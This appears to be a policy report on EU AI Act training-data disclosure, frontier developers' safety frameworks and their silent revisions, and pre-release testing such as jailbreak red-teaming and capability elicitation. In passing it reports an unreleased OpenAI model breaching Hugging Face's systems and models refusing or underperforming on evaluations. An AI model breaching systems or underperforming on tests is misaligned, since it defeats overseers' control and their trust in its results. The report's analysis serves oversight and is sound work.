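The template for the summary is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. It does not cover documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them.

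A provider first identifies the model and gives the types of content, the languages, the latest date of collection and a broad size range. It then describes the sources, and finally explains how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. The required detail depends heavily on the source:

| Source | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest |
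| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Websites crawled by or for the provider | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users of the provider's services | Whether it used their data, from which services, and the types of content |
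| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A narrative description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If Heron-1's developer used 8 trillion tokens from public text datasets, it would have to name each dataset larger than 240 billion tokens. It could not avoid this by splitting a dataset into smaller pieces.

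The domain list is the most useful part for many rights holders. If the developer had crawled 4 million domains, it would have to name 400,000. The list would probably include a national newspaper's domain but not a photographer's small website. A small or medium-sized company that crawled the same 4 million domains would have to name only 1,000. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

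Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, creates a larger gap in disclosure. A provider that uses one of its snapshots reports it as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains in it. Anyone can inspect the archive, but if the provider used only part of it, the template requires the provider to describe only the "general approach" to choosing that part. Two companies with almost the same web data could therefore publish very different amounts of information about it, depending on whether they crawled the web themselves or used Common Crawl.

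Providers must publish the summary on their own website, where people can easily find it, and wherever they distribute the model publicly. Several versions of a model can share one summary if its content would be identical. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, and can leave gaps in those summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it does not check whether the provider used a particular book or photograph. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

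### Trade secrets and rights holders

Rights holders need to know whether a developer used their work before they can negotiate payment, complain or sue. The template gives them only part of that information, since it does not require a list of individual works. It also requires little detail about licensed data, because the Commission reasoned that the rights holders are already parties to the licences. That reasoning is less convincing when a publisher or collecting society signed the licence, since an individual author may not know about it.

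The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* makes the broader objection that transparency should focus on the aspects of development that most affect the world, many of which concern data. By that standard, the form falls short because outsiders do not see its detailed answers on how a provider obtained and selected the data.

Developers have good reasons to resist fuller disclosure. Choosing, filtering and combining data is expensive and affects how capable a model becomes, and a competitor that learned the methods could copy the result without paying for the experiments behind it. A full list of sources could also help claimants sue over copying that the developer believes was lawful. For older models, the developer may never have kept the necessary records.

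As a compromise, the Commission requires details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and lets developers keep the exact mix of data secret. The size ranges are therefore wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Maynard, who compares the published summaries on a personal website, points out that xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 doesn't show how the size of its training data compares with other companies' or which copyrighted works the data contains.

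Developers have a strong trade-secret argument for withholding the mix of their training data, but a much weaker one for withholding whether it includes a particular website. Telling a photographer whether her own domain was in the training data would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. Answering such requests is currently voluntary. Making it compulsory would give small rights holders the answer they most need, although large developers would have to process many requests.

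### How well developers comply

The AI Office's records are confidential, so most of the public evidence concerns training summaries. Compliance was poor at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* examined the disclosures for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, all released after the duty began. OpenAI and Google had put very brief descriptions of the data in their model cards, and Mistral had included a section in its technical documentation, but none of these came close to the detail in the template.

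*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, early 2026) presents a framework for assessing developers' public summaries of training content. The main obstacle was that few summaries were available. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that open-source developers were leading in publishing them. These developers may have less to hide, since many already publish details of their data.

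The situation had improved by August 2026, when the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* covers summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, among others. The Trinity College Dublin researchers found some of these only after a long manual search. Maynard had listed Anthropic and Mistral as absent from his comparison. Either they published their summaries later or he missed them, as a rights holder with less time easily could.

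The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a training-data summary but did not appear to have one. They include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic and several of Google's Gemini models. This is evidence of a problem at frontier developers, but does not prove a breach in each case. A related model's summary may cover the listed model, or a summary may exist on an obscure page. An obscure location would still be a failure, because summaries should be clearly visible under the Commission's notice.

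The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their flagship models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added new companies, so the lower average does not show that every company became more secretive.

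The index scores frontier developers by name, which makes it more useful here than surveys of the whole industry. But it measures what companies tell the public, and most of the documentation under Article 53 is confidential. A company could therefore complete every field of the Model Documentation Form and still receive a low score.

In *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the AI Act. They collected more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe a model, dataset or application. Two people independently classified the possible matches and then settled their disagreements. Many matches were false, often because the search term "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

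Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, contained a relevant mention. Of these, 1,128 carried short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some owners claimed to comply, while others told users that they were responsible for compliance. The statements seldom explained how anyone had complied. The owners of nine cards claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply, and one of them had mistaken the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 operations for a threshold in the Act.

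The 0.033% figure measures mentions of the Act and is not a compliance rate. Most Hugging Face repositories do not contain a general-purpose model whose owner has duties under Article 53, and an owner can publish a proper training summary without mentioning the Act. The search also excluded private repositories, repositories that require users to accept terms before access, and cards in languages other than English. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that neither a mention of the Act nor the lack of one proves whether an owner complies.

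The study shows very little about frontier developers, because it does not break down the results by company and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not put the weights of their flagship models on Hugging Face. It is better evidence about the small companies and individuals who adapt open models. In one discussion included in the study, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said they had retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. A small developer with poor records may find it easier to withdraw an old model than to document it.

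## Published safety frameworks and how they change

Article 53 requires records about models that developers have already trained. A safety framework also covers future models, so the developer does not have to decide what counts as dangerous in the week before a launch. But developers can rewrite even a framework that the law requires them to follow, and outsiders often cannot tell what changed.

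### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A framework links a capability threshold to a test and a set of safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one threshold is a model's ability to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same people could do with only the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models for this ability during development and before deployment. If a model has it, OpenAI must apply strong security controls and, before releasing the model, add safeguards against misuse.

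OpenAI defines two levels of capability in each of three categories:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
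| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

Under the version of its safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model at the High level needs security controls during development and, if the danger is misuse, further safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published this version, so it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified them.

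*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, reports that Google DeepMind's threshold for research and development refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's fivefold figure can be measured, but two people could agree on how fast DeepMind's research was moving and still disagree about whether the acceleration was substantial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

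Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a high score does not prove the model has it. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as the opinions of outside experts, and makes an overall judgement. In some cases it has treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

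In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

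The partial pause was narrower than the halt in the published framework. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical in August, or that it had already worked out the necessary safeguards. The first reply fits poorly with OpenAI's practice of treating an unresolved threshold as crossed. The second is hard to check because the published framework has no Critical standard.

### What the Code and SB 53 require

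The Code's first commitment requires signatories with systemic-risk models to create a framework, follow it and keep it up to date. SB 53 imposes similar duties on large frontier developers.

| Subject | Code of Practice, first commitment | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Risk tiers, with reasons, and criteria for accepting a risk | How the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
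| Safeguards | What the developer will do at each tier | How it chooses safeguards from its test results, and reviews them before release or extensive internal use |
| Forecasts | When it expects a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far | – |
| Outside views | Whether and how outsiders influence its decisions | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
| Responsibility | Who manages the risk | Internal governance that ensures the developer follows the framework |
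| Security and incidents | In other commitments | Protection of unreleased weights; response to critical safety incidents |
| Standards | – | How it uses national, international and industry standards |
| Review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After a change | Changelog explaining how and why; copy to the AI Office within five business days | If the change is material, new text and justification published within 30 days |

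Neither document sets the level of the thresholds. A developer could satisfy both by choosing a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach for years, if it explained its reasoning.

The two sets of rules also differ in what the public can see. Under the Code, the AI Office receives a signatory's full framework, but the public may see only a summary. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the framework itself, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its EU framework. That document does not forecast when a model will reach the next tier. If OpenAI has made this forecast, which the Code requires, it is in the confidential version.

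SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. A company that ignored its own safety policy previously risked little more than criticism, but doing so now breaks state law, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

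How much a framework binds its developer depends on its wording. OpenAI has committed to publishing any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so missing that deadline would breach the framework and therefore SB 53. But OpenAI wrote only that it "may" seek advice from external experts when it assesses a model, so it could consult nobody and still comply.

Under SB 53, a developer can also change its commitments without permission, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days after a material change. A company that expects to break a commitment can therefore weaken it first, though it must explain the change publicly. SB 53 does not define "material modification", as Zhu points out, so the developer initially decides whether a change requires an explanation.

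### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a document for legal compliance alongside an older safety policy. This limits what SB 53 can enforce, because a company's most ambitious promises may be in the older policy, which it has not designated as its legal framework.

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk that AI systems would commit sabotage or escape human control. Under the framework, Anthropic must publish a changelog and justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that the changelog described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the first three from its portal. Readers therefore cannot check the reported changes against the earlier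 texts.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it has separated Anthropic's own commitments from recommendations for the industry, which do not bind the company. Anthropic also produces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, setting out its plans for improving safety, and Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Version 3.0 loosened several commitments that Anthropic had made regardless of what its competitors did, including a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

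OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers more kinds of harm than its *Preparedness Framework* but has a weaker commitment on halting development. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its highest cyber tier uses almost the same words as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold, but it does not repeat the promise to halt development and allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator trying to enforce the halt would have to argue that the two documents form a single framework, and OpenAI's statement that they "together describe" its practices gives that argument some support.

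Legal requirements have also led OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would rely on terms of service and monitoring instead. The blogger thezvi found the argument for this unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Signatories of the Code must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes it. But OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and sets no tiers for manipulation, so a developer can include a risk in its framework without setting a threshold that would trigger action.

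### OpenAI's promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. It believed that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The announcement followed the warning about Astra and a breach of Hugging Face's systems by another unreleased OpenAI model.

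OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by early December. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. That framework may be part of the rewrite or a separate document. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The April 2025 version therefore seems to be the latest public one.

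OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its published policy. The company requires automated monitoring of every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin. This is a stronger safeguard than OpenAI had before, but the company could withdraw it without amending the *Preparedness Framework*.

### The Silent Revision study

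In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers could learn about framework revisions from developers' own accounts of them. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Only seven developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments that were either in the earlier version or new in the later one.

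A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength (for example, by replacing "must" with "may"), disclosure or consequences. Zhu then checked whether the developer's changelog or announcement disclosed the change. A change was "announced" if a reader would learn from the text that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the text mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without explaining how it had changed. It was "silent" if the text did not mention it even in general terms.

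The study has two measures of undisclosed change:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes five material changes. Its changelog explains two, describes two others only as "updates to our testing procedures", and omits the fifth. Counting the omitted change and the two vaguely described ones gives a strict rate of 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Counting only the omitted change gives a lenient rate of 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

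Developers gave an account of what had changed in eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was therefore 30%, and including partially announced changes gives the strict rate of 64%.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
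|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
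| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

The headline rates leave out the worst and best disclosure. xAI published no account of its four revisions, and counting all 88 of its changes as undisclosed would raise the strict rate to about 71%. Anthropic published redlines, which mark every change to the text, for five other revisions. Zhu gave redlines a rate of zero and excluded them from the total.

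Some of the undisclosed changes were important. DeepMind's research threshold used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. DeepMind removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. It replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation and did not list the change in its twelve-item changelog. Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

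Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Relocation does not always weaken a commitment. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework, where they may have more legal force. But there were few relocations, and the 75% figure did not change when Zhu excluded them.

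The difference in disclosure is harder to dismiss. On the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to conceal the weakenings, since the people who write a changelog may care more about the new measures they worked on.

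Longer accounts did little to help. Revisions with an itemised list had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for those with only a narrative explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to disclose more. Zhu tested the value of redlines by tracing Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, but the written accounts published with it omitted two.

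### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model did the first round of coding, using rules Zhu had written. Zhu, the only human coder, then settled disputed cases. Later checks also used Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Their agreement shows that different models can apply the rules in similar ways, but not that independent human readers would reach the same results.

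The models agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Two additional models scored about 0.6 when classifying changes as announced, partially announced or silent, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. On the same sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes, so the main finding holds but the exact percentage is uncertain.

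The lenient rate depends more on Zhu's judgement than the strict rate does. During later checks, Zhu reclassified 84 changes from silent to partially announced, enough on their own to lower the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points. This did not affect the strict rate, which counts both categories as undisclosed. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

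There is little evidence so far on whether SB 53 has improved disclosure. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. These samples are tiny, and one of the later revisions was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is separate from its compliance framework. The study also does not compare these revisions with other industries, so it is unclear whether a rate of 64% is unusual.

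### Revision and accountability

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. When OpenAI updated the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, it explained that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace. It had also learned more about which risks to prioritise. When OpenAI wrote the framework in 2023, it could not anticipate everything that Astra would require three years later. If the law prohibited developers from loosening commitments, they would probably make fewer of them.

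There are also reasonable arguments for and against some revisions. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards. The new rule lets people benefit from a capable model that its developer has made safe enough. But it also relies much more on the developer's judgement of its own safeguards, when the developer has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Zhu's coding records the direction of a change but not whether it was justified.

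Zhu proposes letting developers revise their commitments but requiring them to list every material change and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. SB 53 requires a justification and the Code requires a changelog, but a general statement about a group of commitments can satisfy either. A full list would take little work because the developer already has both texts. Redlines alone would not be enough, since a reader may have to search through hundreds of trivial edits to find one important change. The AI Office, which already receives each update from signatories, could start checking this now.

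A published framework can still be weak. Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, which suggests that developers could improve considerably by copying one another but would still fall well short of the standard. Common weaknesses included the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development. The scores apply only to the versions assessed, and several developers have since revised their frameworks.

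The criteria assess what a developer has written, so a high score would not prove that a framework prevents harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts, concludes that the effectiveness of frameworks is uncertain. Developers have had few chances to test their most demanding commitments. When OpenAI encountered its first potentially Critical model, it announced a rewrite of its framework two weeks before it formally placed the model at that level.

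## Risk assessment and testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to find out which of the thresholds already set in its safety framework the model has reached. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use.

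The Act says little about how to assess risks and test models before release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these duties, breaks the work into steps. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, which helps explain why it is so demanding.

### The Code's risk process

The process starts with a list of risks. Every signatory must assess four:

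- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model could make attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or more destructive
- cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

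The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Invented legal citations, for example, can do real harm but would probably fail the first condition because much weaker models also produce them.

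For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, the developer of Heron-1, the example model from earlier sections, might describe a criminal gang with little technical skill using the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it. The Code lets the developer decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them.

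The developer then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models, and uses it to design tests. Some tests must be open-ended, because a fixed list of tasks would miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

The results feed into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. For the hospital scenario, a simple version is:

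attacks per year = gangs that try × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed because of the model

If 200 gangs a year try to use a model for an attack, 10% get past the safeguards and 5% of those succeed, the model causes 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 attack a year. The Code does not require this kind of calculation. A signatory can instead rate a risk "moderate", or describe it as unlikely but severe. Using words may be more honest when the numbers would be guesses, but two developers could use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

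Finally, the developer compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A signatory can use other criteria for risks it has identified itself, but the four listed risks must have tiers. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, which is one of the four, so either the confidential version contains them or OpenAI is not following this part of the Code.

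Safeguards that the developer adds before reassessing an unacceptable risk have to withstand people trying to defeat them and suit the form of release. Heron-1's developer can rely on filters and vetted access only because the developer keeps the model on its own servers. In the hospital scenario, better filters that let only 1% of gangs through would reduce the estimate to one attack every ten years, if the developer had measured their effectiveness correctly.

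### The safety margin

Because such measurements can be wrong, the European Commission requires a safety margin between the assessed risk and the level the developer would refuse to accept. The margin has to allow for missed abilities, failed safeguards, and improvements in the model after the assessment. If 30% of the gangs got past Heron-1's safeguards instead of 10%, there would be three attacks a year instead of one. A developer willing to accept one attack a year should therefore not approve a model with an estimate of exactly one.

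The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, but it has to be "appropriate" and the developer has to justify it. A developer can widen the margin by making its filters stricter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The company kept this margin while it worked to stop the automated filters that check conversations for dangerous content (classifiers) from blocking harmless requests.

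Developers have a reason to narrow a wide margin because it hinders legitimate users. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026. It continued to block research that could also serve a weapons programme, such as virology. If most of the requests it stopped blocking were false positives, the change did little to reduce safety, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they were.

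### Models that are "similarly safe"

A signatory can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already accepted. The signatory compares the two models separately for each risk, so a new model might qualify for manipulation but not for cyber offence. To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different scenario for harm. It must score no higher than the older model on benchmarks of general ability and of the ability relevant to that risk, although the signatory can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no other known difference that would make it more dangerous.

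The older model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. If the new model qualifies, the signatory does not have to appoint external evaluators to test it for that risk. If the older model later turns out not to be safe enough to serve as a reference, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

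This is sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, but small increases in capability can add up. If each new model were 2% more capable than the last and then became the reference for the next, the tenth would be about 22% more capable than the original. The Code does not clearly rule out this sequence, although the developer would have to overlook the cumulative change each time it considered new scenarios.

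Developers also compare models in their ordinary risk assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, begins its risk summary by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed the risk of Fable 5 acting against its developer's intentions as very low.

### The main kinds of test

The Code requires tests to be rigorous enough that their results are accurate, reproducible and applicable outside the test, but it does not prescribe particular tests. Developers usually combine several kinds of test. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards.

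| Kind of test | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Virology questions that include images | Measures knowledge, which may not help someone in a laboratory |
| Agent task | Planning every stage of acquiring a virus | An automatic grader may accept a plan that would fail in reality |
| Red-teaming | Weapons experts try to develop a catastrophic plan with the model's help and rate its contribution | There are few experts, and they disagree |
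| Human uplift trial | Novices attempt laboratory work, some with a model and some without | Slow, expensive and soon out of date |
| Safeguard test | Testers try to get past the classifiers | Failing to find a jailbreak does not prove that there isn't one |

The first four kinds of test mainly measure what a model could do for an attacker. Testers often run these on a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Safeguard tests measure how much of that ability an attacker could access in the released product. A developer needs both results because a very capable model with weak filters can be more dangerous than a slightly more capable one with strong filters.

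### Eliciting a model's full ability

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out, called elicitation, may require testers to write better instructions, give the model tools, let it reason for longer or fine-tune it on similar tasks. They also have to check for refusals and software faults that lowered the score.

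Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance that a model succeeds at a task at least once. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt would usually record a failure. An attacker who could make 50 independent attempts and recognise a success would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once.

The Code requires testers to draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. They must also give the model the kinds of tools it would have in expected products. The developer must give its testing teams enough computing power, staff and time, which the Code puts at 20 working days or more for most risks and methods.

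Elicitation can distort results in other ways. The released version of Mythos 5.1 refused some of Anthropic's biology tasks, so the company used scores from an earlier, helpful-only version for several of them. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions, but suggested that some of the weaknesses it observed might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released one.

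### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With a CB-2 model, a well-funded team could complete a project that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

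Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. This judgment relied heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

The evidence for CB-1 is fairly strong. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the question set with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse when asked to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this last test predicts real-world success and plans to drop it.

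None of these results proves that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic accepts that it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed CB-1, so it assumes the model has. This is reasonable because a mistaken assumption would block some biologists unnecessarily, whereas the opposite mistake could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

The CB-2 judgement is harder. Experts in biological defence rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that the model had guessed. The model also kept returning to the same design, however they prompted it.

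Anthropic's argument depends on who catches such mistakes. People who knew how to challenge the model found its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The model has not replaced the expert if a team still needs one to notice a wrong dose.

An exercise run by Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, suggests the opposite. Five teams spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist and someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

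That result is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. There are good reasons not to treat it as decisive, since only five teams took part, the generalists had doctorates, and a written plan for protecting crops is much easier to produce than a working weapon. But the exercise was a more direct test than the question sets of whether the model can substitute for experts, and the model did well.

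The finding that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 is plausible but not secure. Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty about the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, and it gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which offer some protection if the judgement is wrong. Outside testing added little on this question because METR (2026), which tests frontier models, examined Opus 5.5's effect on AI research and did not try to verify any of Anthropic's thresholds.

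### A laboratory trial with novices

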